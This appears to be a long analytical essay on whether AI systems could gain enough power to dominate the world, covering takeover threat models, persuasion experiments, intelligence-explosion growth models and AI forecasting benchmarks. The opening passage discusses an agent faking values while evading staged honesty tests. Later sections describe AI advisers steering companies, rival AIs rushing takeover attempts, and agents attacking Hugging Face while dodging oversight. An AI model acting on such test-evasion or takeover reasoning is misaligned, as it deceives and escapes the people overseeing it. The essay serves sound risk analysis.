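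Besides looking at the record, the company could have staged opportunities to steal and watched what the agent did. Unlike an honest agent, one that steals whenever it thinks an opportunity is real would have to recognise every staged one to avoid being caught. If it recognises each one 95% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of getting through 50 of them (0.95⁵⁰). It could behave well whenever it was unsure, but then it would pass up real opportunities too.

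Critics can therefore fairly argue that holding a value may be an easier way to earn trust than faking it. Faking a value is hard because a deceptive agent has to predict when it is being tested. This would be less difficult for an agent that was better at recognising tests, or for one whose owners didn't test it.

### Setting priorities over years

A plan that lasts for years involves choosing between many aims, such as buying computers, making allies and avoiding attention. These are instrumental goals, so a means-ends agent can rank them by how much each would contribute to its final goal, and update the ranking as circumstances change, without goal reflection.

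Vague final goals are harder to deal with. A system built to make paperclips could eventually discover how to make them a few atoms wide, or how to simulate them on a computer, and its goal may not specify whether these count. The system would then have to interpret its goal, and critics could argue that this already amounts to reflection.

Interpreting a goal is different from assessing it. A judge can decide whether an old law about carriages covers bicycles without asking whether the law is just. The paperclip maker could also postpone interpreting its goal, because more energy and more computers would help it on almost any interpretation. But the critics have a point about systems whose goals nobody has written down. If such a system has to work out its goals as it goes along, interpretation could change its behavior as much as a change of goal would. That makes its future aims harder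 to predict, and gives no particular reason to expect them to be harmless.

Small error rates also add up over long plans. If a plan has 100 steps and any failure ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the plan only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. It can also improve its chances by noticing and repairing mistakes. Reliability and repair are both means-ends skills, so a system may fail at long plans for reasons unrelated to ethics.

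### Would a few skills be enough?

Müller and Cannon doubt that any system could be broad enough to dominate the world and still lack ethical reflection. Their doubt is most persuasive if dominance requires surpassing humans at everything, but several writers on AI risk think dominance requires much less.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets three conditions for the kind of system that worries him:

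- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

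A means-ends agent could meet all three conditions. A predictor could meet the first and have the knowledge that the third requires, but it would fail the second because it doesn't carry out plans. None of the conditions requires a system to assess final goals. A system could also meet them while being hopeless at many things people do well, as long as it was excellent at some of the tasks that bring power.

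Carlsmith is less concerned than Bostrom with a single system taking over the world. He asks whether many power-seeking systems could together leave almost all of humanity permanently without power, which would not require any one of them to have a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't think his three conditions make this inevitable. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He grants in a footnote that the broader comparison between humans and other species may require AI to replace more human abilities than his first condition does.

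*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) makes a similar point with the term "crucial capabilities". Sotala imagines an AI that has only the abilities necessary for a takeover. It might not count as a superintelligence in the usual sense, because it wouldn't surpass people in every domain, but it could be just as dangerous. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and says there are no doubt other crucial capabilities.

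How capable the AI must be depends on the defences it faces and the position it holds. A given level of skill with biological weapons is more dangerous if the world has weak defences against disease. Ordinary human intelligence can be enough in the right position, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

These examples also show that destroying is easier than dominating. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as a lead large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as ten million deaths or more. An AI with a deadly virus might have that advantage and still be unable to keep its power supply running once the engineers were dead. To dominate, it would have to keep people working for it or replace them with machines, and both take skills unrelated to weapons.

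*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay, proposes watching for AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategy. The essay says this currently includes predicting people and groups, social skills such as persuasion and building coalitions, and planning over years. An agent that lacks some other ability, such as physically solving a Rubik's Cube, can pay or persuade someone who has it. This is a good reason to think gaps in ability needn't stop a takeover, but an agent that relies on others needs money and people who will cooperate.

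### Does foresight run out?

If strategy is the crucial skill, it matters how much better than humans a machine could be at it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that a machine would probably not be much better. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but they distinguish work with short-term goals from work with long-term goals. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can be sure that a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it.

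People who oppose a scheming AI would have AI engineers, analysts and advisers of their own, all working on short-term tasks. The scheming AI would therefore have to be stronger than people with that help. Barak and Edelman think this would happen only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than other AIs in several key domains.

Their main reason for doubting this is that the world is chaotic, in the sense that small uncertainties grow into large ones. A simple calculation shows how quickly this limits foresight. If a forecast's error doubles every day, the forecast stays useful for

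$$t = \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

days, where $e$ is the error at the start and $E$ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. If $E$ is 1,000 times $e$, the forecast lasts about 10 days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend it only to about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement to about 30. Past some point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

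Barak and Edelman assess Bostrom's six skills. They assign hacking, technology research and economic production to engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run companies or countries. They think hardware may limit how far an AI can improve itself. They are sceptical about social manipulation because an advantage in intelligence can be of little help, as when a person tries to get a bone from a dog. They also expect chaos to reduce any advantage in strategy.

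Barak and Edelman also cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and future economists about 1. The future heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw mental ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

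These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The scores of company heads rise with company size, from 0.4 at the smallest firms in the table to 0.85 at the largest, so ability may matter more in bigger jobs. Leaders may also be exceptional at reading people or winning allies, which are means-ends skills that the tests probably didn't measure. And we can learn little about a machine far outside the human range by comparing people with one another.

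Some of the essay's other evidence is out of date. In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but companies now routinely use it to train language models for long tasks. The argument from chaos doesn't depend on this evidence, so it needs a separate answer.

The usual reply is that a contest depends on which side can see further ahead. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose when to attack, even if neither side can forecast next month's weather. The argument being answered also seems to prove too much, since it would imply that differences in strategic skill between human leaders hardly matter. And an AI wouldn't need to be better at every kind of long-term planning, because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, it has to find only one strategy that gives it a significant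 advantage.

An AI might not need a long-term strategy at all. It could gain power through a series of short contests, each of which it was slightly more likely to win. In a simple model of this, two sides share 20 units of resources, and the winner of each contest takes one unit from the loser until one side has everything. If the AI starts with $k$ units and wins each contest with probability $p$, its chance of ending up with all 20 is

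$$\frac{1-(q/p)^{k}}{1-(q/p)^{20}}$$

where $q = 1-p$. When the sides are equally skilled, the chance is simply $k/20$.

| AI's starting resources | Wins 50% of contests | Wins 55% | Wins 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 19% | 57% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 65% | 99% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

In the model, an AI that starts with equal resources and wins 55% of the contests has an 88% chance of taking everything, so a small edge can be decisive. But if it starts with a twentieth of the resources, the same edge leaves it with an 81% chance of losing everything. The model favors the AI in one respect, because the AI's opponents never learn from defeat, call for help or refuse to play.

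Barak and Edelman's argument gives good reason to doubt that a machine could win through an elaborate plan spanning decades, but no good reason to doubt that a modest advantage could build up. Whether it did would depend on how well people with AI help could keep up and on the machine's starting position.

### Skill and power

Bostrom counts an AI's ability in any of his six skills as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be a better hacker than any person alive and still fall far short of that standard, because it would face whole security industries with AI systems of their own.

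The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A supercomputer might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not dominant, rather than as a human is to a mouse.

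Carlsmith acknowledges that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He also acknowledges that a single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of human power comes from knowledge and technology that people have built up together over generations. As Barak and Edelman say, Newton wasn't necessarily cleverer than Archimedes, but he had more knowledge to build on.

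This counts against the idea that raw intelligence is enough. It is less reassuring about AI than it seems, because a machine trained on human writing starts with much of what those generations learned, though not with their property, legal rights or control of institutions.

One participant in the reading group worried about an AI so good at trading shares that it acquired most of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would close the stock markets long before then and make people buy shares in person, on paper. The AI's trading skill would be undiminished, but its gains would depend on rules that other people could change. Those people would have to notice in time, though, and agree to give up markets that many of them profited from.

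Bostrom also argues that a patient, well-coordinated agent without rivals could eventually take over much of the reachable universe with no more than human intelligence. On this view, conflict and carelessness keep humanity from expanding into space more than lack of ability does. An AI that wanted to dominate the world would first have to get rid of its rivals, which is harder.

People could also give the AI power. Sotala lists reasons why they might release an AI or put it in charge of a company, including competition, ideology and misplaced confidence that it is safe. An AI could even run a company while officially confined. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, no manager would want to risk their job by ignoring its advice. In his example, an AI adviser, without needing to escape confinement, guides a large technology company into increasingly questionable decisions until the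 company is too powerful for anyone to stop.

Competition from rival AIs could lead an AI to attempt a takeover before it is ready. An AI might have a 10% chance of taking over if it acts now, and a 60% chance if it spends a year preparing. If there is a 90% chance that another AI will take over during that year, waiting gives it only a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6), so it acts now, though it will probably fail. Sotala expects that several competing AIs could each have a reason to move early. Such attempts could kill a great many people, but they could also alert the rest of the world before any AI was strong enough to win.

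Developers can also limit what a skilled system can do by restricting its access to money, networks and people. In the discussion below *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, its author remarks that an agent inside a perfectly sealed simulation has no strategic power, and a participant adds that a small agent on a laptop with hardly any money wouldn't get far. These restrictions protect people only if the system can't persuade someone to lift or bypass them.

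### Testing AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports the most direct test so far of one of the six skills. Its four experiments, which the UK AI Security Institute supported, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

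The AI models moved people about 13 points further than a non-political chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse, although most of them were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
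| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Afterwards, 43 of them practised for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This training cut the AI's lead, measured within each study, from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

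The AI lost its advantage over the trained debaters when the researchers held it to a similar message length and speed. It normally wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

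So the AI won largely by delivering a lot of relevant information quickly, and apparently not by any special insight into its listeners' feelings. Barak and Edelman had predicted that fast information processing would be AI's main advantage. They doubted that it would help much with manipulating people, but it helped a good deal in these short written conversations.

The final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

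The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

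These are strong results about persuading strangers by text, but taking power would require more. A plot might depend on getting a particular guard or official to do something risky and wrong and keep quiet about it for months, which is a very different decision from giving away a few pence. The researchers also note that people may be harder to persuade against the advice of friends and others they trust. On the other hand, an AI could talk to the same person every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

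The experiments also don't show who would benefit from AI persuasion. The AI argued for positions that people had picked in advance, as it might for a political campaign or a company. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that whoever has the best systems could gain power, or that the companies supplying them could, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

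### Hacking, and the values that come with current models

OpenAI's agents showed a different mix of skills when they attacked Hugging Face. The attack took hacking and coordination well beyond what a chess program or a chatbot does. But the agents were much better at the technical work, where they could see whether a step had succeeded, than at judging what their overseers would do, and they spent much of their effort avoiding a check that didn't exist.

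This pattern fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI will be strongest at tasks with quick feedback. One incident can't show how long the weakness will last. The agents also weren't trying to take over anything, and they didn't have to obtain the computers they ran on or keep them running against determined opposition. Neither the attack nor the persuasion experiments measured the ability to dominate.

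Both are also imperfect tests of what a minimal means-ends agent could do, because the language models had learned human moral concepts and their developers had trained them towards certain values. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. These ratings measure how the AI came across, so we can't tell from them whether anything like concern for the listener influenced what it wrote, or whether a system without such concern would have written the same words.

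Researchers could test this by giving the persuasion task to two versions of one model, one with its usual values and one made callous by the kind of further training Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o. If the callous version persuaded people just as well, that would be evidence that a system can use its knowledge of human values without sharing them. If it did much worse, and a general loss of ability didn't explain the gap, the critics would have their first experimental evidence that one of the six skills depends on decent values.

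## Could a system improve its own predictions fast enough to dominate?

An AI that is too weak to take over today might later become strong enough. Bostrom argues that a system could use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, repeat this with each gain, and so pull far ahead of everyone else. Writers on AI risk call this an intelligence explosion. *Don't Fear the Reaper*, by Sebastian Benthall, argues that such an explosion is very unlikely, because a system can do little to improve its predictions by changing only itself.

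### The growth equation

Benthall starts from a simple model in Bostrom's 2014 book:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

- $I$ is the system's intelligence, and $dI/dt$ is how fast it grows.
- $O$ is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system.
- $R$ is recalcitrance, which is how strongly the system's intelligence resists further improvement.

Benthall writes the effort as $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\alpha I$ is the system's own contribution and $\beta$ is the contribution from outside, for example from a team of researchers.

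Suppose the system's intelligence, $I$, starts at 1, and the system gets no outside help and has an optimisation power of $0.5I$. If recalcitrance stays at 1, each gain speeds up the next, so intelligence grows exponentially and reaches $e^{5}$, or about 148, after ten periods.

Now suppose that recalcitrance rises with intelligence, so that $R = 0.5I + 1$. The system still applies more effort as it improves, but each improvement is also harder to find. Its growth per period is $0.5I/(0.5I+1)$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. After ten periods its intelligence is only about 7, and its growth is nearly linear from then on.

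Benthall compares these two kinds of growth. The middle column below adds a case in which recalcitrance rises more slowly, as the square root of intelligence.

| Periods | $R = 1$ | $R = \sqrt{I}$ | $R = 0.5I + 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 148 | 12 | 7 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 36 | 15.5 |

Benthall thinks recalcitrance might rise because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. That is plausible, but the middle column shows that rising recalcitrance isn't enough to make growth linear. Recalcitrance has to rise about as fast as the system's effort.

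The model also has no units, as Benthall points out. If people measured intelligence by its logarithm, the first column would rise by 0.5 per period and look like slow, linear growth. Chess ratings work much like this, since a 200-point gap means roughly the same odds of winning at any level. The equation doesn't set the length of a period either. A gain of 1 per period would be slow if a period lasted ten years, but if it lasted an afternoon, people would have little time to react.

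### Four ways to predict better

To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, because many other skills depend on it. For example, hacking involves predicting computers, and manipulation involves predicting people. He argues that if prediction is very hard to improve, a system can't set off an intelligence explosion on its own.

He models the predictor with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

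$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis and $D$ is the data. $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability the predictor assigns to $H$ before it receives the data, and $P(H \mid D)$ is the probability it assigns afterwards.

Suppose a mining company's AI gives a hill a 20% chance of containing a copper deposit. A test drill finds traces of copper in 90% of hills that contain a deposit and in 30% of those that don't. If the drill finds traces in this hill, the AI should raise the probability of a deposit to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%.

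Benthall identifies four ways to improve a predictor like this, and considers what limits each:

- Accuracy of computation: many real systems only approximate Bayes' rule, so they can get closer to it. But once the AI has calculated 43% exactly, better arithmetic can't help.
- Speed: the AI can find a faster method, but its hardware sets a maximum. It would also get the same 43%, only sooner.
- Prior: if the AI had started at 60%, it would now be at 82%, which would be better if the hill does contain copper. But the prior is by definition what the AI believes before it learns anything, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one. Benthall calls its recalcitrance infinite.
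- Data: a second, independent drill that also found traces would raise the probability to 69%. Benthall sees no upper limit here. But the AI has to interact with the world to get more data, so the difficulty depends on its surroundings. More data can also make its forecasts worse if they come from a biased sample.

Benthall concludes that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms. It would need faster hardware and better data, and if these became harder to find as it improved, recalcitrance would rise and growth would slow. The paper's subtitle calls it a refutation of Bostrom, but he acknowledges at the end that his argument isn't decisive.

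### How close are the limits?

A limit constrains a system only when the system is close to it. For example, we can't tell whether a runner can beat her own record from the fact that no one can finish a marathon in zero seconds.

Applying Bayes' rule exactly is infeasible for most real problems. A predictor that considers 30 yes-or-no facts faces more than a billion combinations, and with 300 facts there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Every real predictor therefore has to approximate, and some approximations can be vastly better than others. Exact calculation does limit how accurate a predictor can be, but real predictors may be too far from that limit for it to restrict their improvement much.

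The limit on speed has a similar weakness. Hardware limits how many operations a computer can perform per second, but not how much it can achieve with each one. On the same machine, a program searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million will check about half a million names on average if it reads from the top, but only about 20 if it keeps halving the list. Researchers call such gains algorithmic efficiency. They must run out eventually, since any program needs at least one check to find the name, but Benthall gives no reason to think that AI systems are near that point.

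Benthall's claim about priors is true by definition, but it leaves out much of what learning does in practice. Suppose the mining AI reviews its records of 100 similar hills and finds that 60 contained copper. It will sensibly start the next survey with a 60% chance of copper instead of 20%. Benthall could answer that the AI has used data to do this and hasn't changed its original prior. That is correct, but the AI already had those records and didn't need to collect new data.

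A neural network's design and training method also act as a kind of prior, because they make some patterns easier for it to learn than others. Engineers can try many designs and keep those that learn best, and a capable AI could do the same.

Some priors cannot be corrected by reasoning alone. The dogmatic version of AIXI, for example, could never have corrected its false belief by calculation, because it needed to try something new and observe the result.

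### Getting data and hardware

Benthall's argument is strongest for a predictor that can't act. Such a system can't collect new data or buy a faster computer, so unless its owners provide these, it can improve only by making better use of the data and hardware it already has.

A means-ends agent can also run experiments, earn money to buy computers, or steal access to them. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, it would have a reason to do so whatever its final goal. Benthall's conclusion about self-modification would still apply to this agent but would no longer rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one occurred would depend on how hard it was to get data and hardware, and Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown.

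An agent might also need less new data than Benthall's argument suggests. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that a learner can get feedback from records. Chess players study published games by guessing the grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, and they spend more time on this than on playing live opponents. An AI could do the same with the internet's enormous store of recorded conversations, forum arguments and videos, predicting what people did next and then checking.

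Sotala thinks an AI could also learn software security and mathematics largely from existing material, whereas physics would probably require new experiments. The AI could begin with the subjects that need the least contact with the world and use what it learned to write better algorithms for itself. His suggestion about mathematics looks more plausible now that language models can solve important open problems, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster's account of AI forecasting, notes.

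Records have limits too. They show what people did in past situations, so an AI planning something unprecedented would find few similar cases. They can also mislead an agent about the effects of its own actions, as the reservoir's records did by making open gates look dangerous.

Nobody knows how much faster than humans a machine could learn. Sotala argues that human intelligence is limited by things like the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes, which have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly where these limits fall. He cites a long-running study of gifted young people to show that the benefits continue at the top of the human range. About 1% of the general population have earned a patent, compared with 3.8% of the bottom quarter of the study's top 1%, 7.5% of its top quarter, and 19% of a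 group with one-in-10,000 ability. These figures suggest that more ability keeps helping people to invent things. It is less clear whether it also keeps helping them to gain power, and Barak and Edelman's Swedish test scores suggested that ability is more weakly linked to power.

If data and hardware are the bottleneck, then, as Benthall suggests, regulators of computing hardware and data storage may have more influence over the future of AI than the people who design its algorithms. His suggestion makes sense even if an agent could acquire data and hardware, because regulators could make them harder to acquire.

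### Limits in the world itself

Some limits on prediction, such as chaos, don't depend on the predictor. Chaos was Barak and Edelman's reason for doubting that AI would be much better than people at long-term strategy. An early draft of Sotala's paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), quotes a similar argument from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence writes that beyond a certain time, things become "too misty to compute any more", and that extra computing power doesn't help because uncertainty dominates.

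Societies may be especially hard to forecast. The same draft describes a study by Philip Tetlock, who spent fifteen years testing experts' long-term political forecasts and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

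Skill can still matter in an unpredictable world. Kahneman and Klein give the examples of poker and warfare, where no move guarantees success but the best moves reliably improve the odds. People also differed widely in forecasting accuracy in Tetlock's later tournament. The best participants, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they can't have tripled their range by considering vastly more possibilities. But this compares them with ordinary forecasters, and further improvement might be much harder for a machine that started at the level of the best.

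The limits of what anyone can predict also change over time. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory. Sotala suggests that individual people's behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, and notes that programs can already judge someone's personality from their Facebook "likes" slightly better than their friends can.

He concludes that no AI could plan world conquest for every contingency in advance, but that it might not need to. Expert players can't work out a whole game in advance either, and they beat novices by responding better to each new position. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could forecast how governments would react to one. An AI that worked out the consequences of such an event faster than its opponents would have an advantage even if it had not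 predicted the event.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting near-term events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professionals against the ten best AI forecasters, which it calls bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores over two years. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

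| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

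Other results support the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that its method of projecting their scores forward becomes less reliable with time.

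Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also argues that AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. When researchers showed market prices to GPT-4.5, an earlier model, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

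The market is hard to beat. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August, and corrected for the fact that about 26 of them would pass an ordinary significance test by luck. After the correction, no entrant, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market price it was given. Being as good as one expert therefore isn't enough to get rich or powerful by forecasting, because a forecaster has to be better than the market, which already combines many people's knowledge.

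A few people seem to be making money with AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times, one developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best results among many gamblers always owe a lot to luck. Another company, FutureSearch, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June.

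These systems owe much of their success to speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. The AI's forecasts can still be overconfident, and it sometimes misses connections that other forecasters would make.

It is harder to tell how much room for improvement remains. Suppose each event in a set has a true chance of 70%. On the scale that Tetlock used, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.5, a forecaster who always says 70% averages 0.42, and one who always says 60% averages 0.44. Knowing the exact probability improves the score by only 0.02, and the remaining 0.42 is due to chance. Humans and machines may therefore score about the same on some questions because neither can do much better. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't think its benchmark has reached that point.

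### Forecasts for choosing actions

A means-ends agent needs to forecast what would happen if it acted, but forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

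Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then persist, so the opposition's victory would predict hardship without causing it. Researchers can't rerun an election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes.

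Long-range forecasts are even less tested, because checking them takes decades. The best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. A system that planned to improve itself would need good forecasts of AI progress, although it could learn more from its own experiments than outsiders can from the news.

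### Who does the improving?

Fast progress in AI doesn't prove that AI systems are improving themselves. In *AI #197*, a weekly review of AI news, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity expresses a model's average log loss as a number of options, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. It measures prediction directly, and it can't fall below a certain level because people's word choices aren't perfectly predictable. But perplexity could fall because of more chips, better data, human ideas or the models' own ideas.

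In Benthall's formula, optimisation power combines the effort that human researchers and the system itself put into improving the system. If the humans contribute 9 units and the system contributes 1, doubling the system's intelligence raises the total from 10 to 11, so progress speeds up by only 10%. If the system contributes 9 units and the humans 1, the same doubling raises the total from 10 to 19, so progress speeds up by 90%. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the system to contribute a large share of the effort. Until it does, the growth of AI depends mainly on the people and money behind it.

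Even automating a large share of the research might not be enough. If a project takes four weeks of thinking and programming and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run, making the thinking and programming instant would only cut it from ten weeks to six. To go faster, the system would have to get more computers or find ways to learn as much from shorter experiments.

### Rivals improve too

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over others, so a system that improves rapidly may get no closer to dominance if its rivals improve just as fast. Suppose two systems follow the same growth curve, but one started one period earlier. The table shows how far ahead the leader is.

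| Periods since the leader started | Leader's lead if $R = 1$ | Leader's lead if $R = 0.5I + 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 30 | 65% | 4% |

If recalcitrance is constant, both systems undergo an intelligence explosion and the leader's proportional lead never changes. If it rises, the follower almost catches up. The leader pulls away only if something breaks the symmetry, for example if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, or if the leader uses its early advantage to take its rival's computers.

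A head start gives a larger advantage when ability grows quickly. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If ability doubled every year, a system with a six-month lead would be about 1.4 times as able as its followers, but if ability doubled every month, it would be 64 times as able. Followers can shorten the delay by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its software, so a leader that expected this would have a strong reason for secrecy.

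Benthall expects that if growth isn't explosive, the future will contain many systems competing for computing power and data, with no single one in control. Sotala adds that by the time anyone builds a general AI, people will also have sophisticated specialised systems, some of which could detect it and respond.

Weaker rivals could also join forces. After ten periods of exponential growth, the leader in the table has an intelligence of 148, while two followers that started a period later have 90 each, or 180 together. How much joining forces helps depends on the contest. When searching software for flaws, two teams can divide the code and check more of it than one better team, but in chess, a hundred club players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster.
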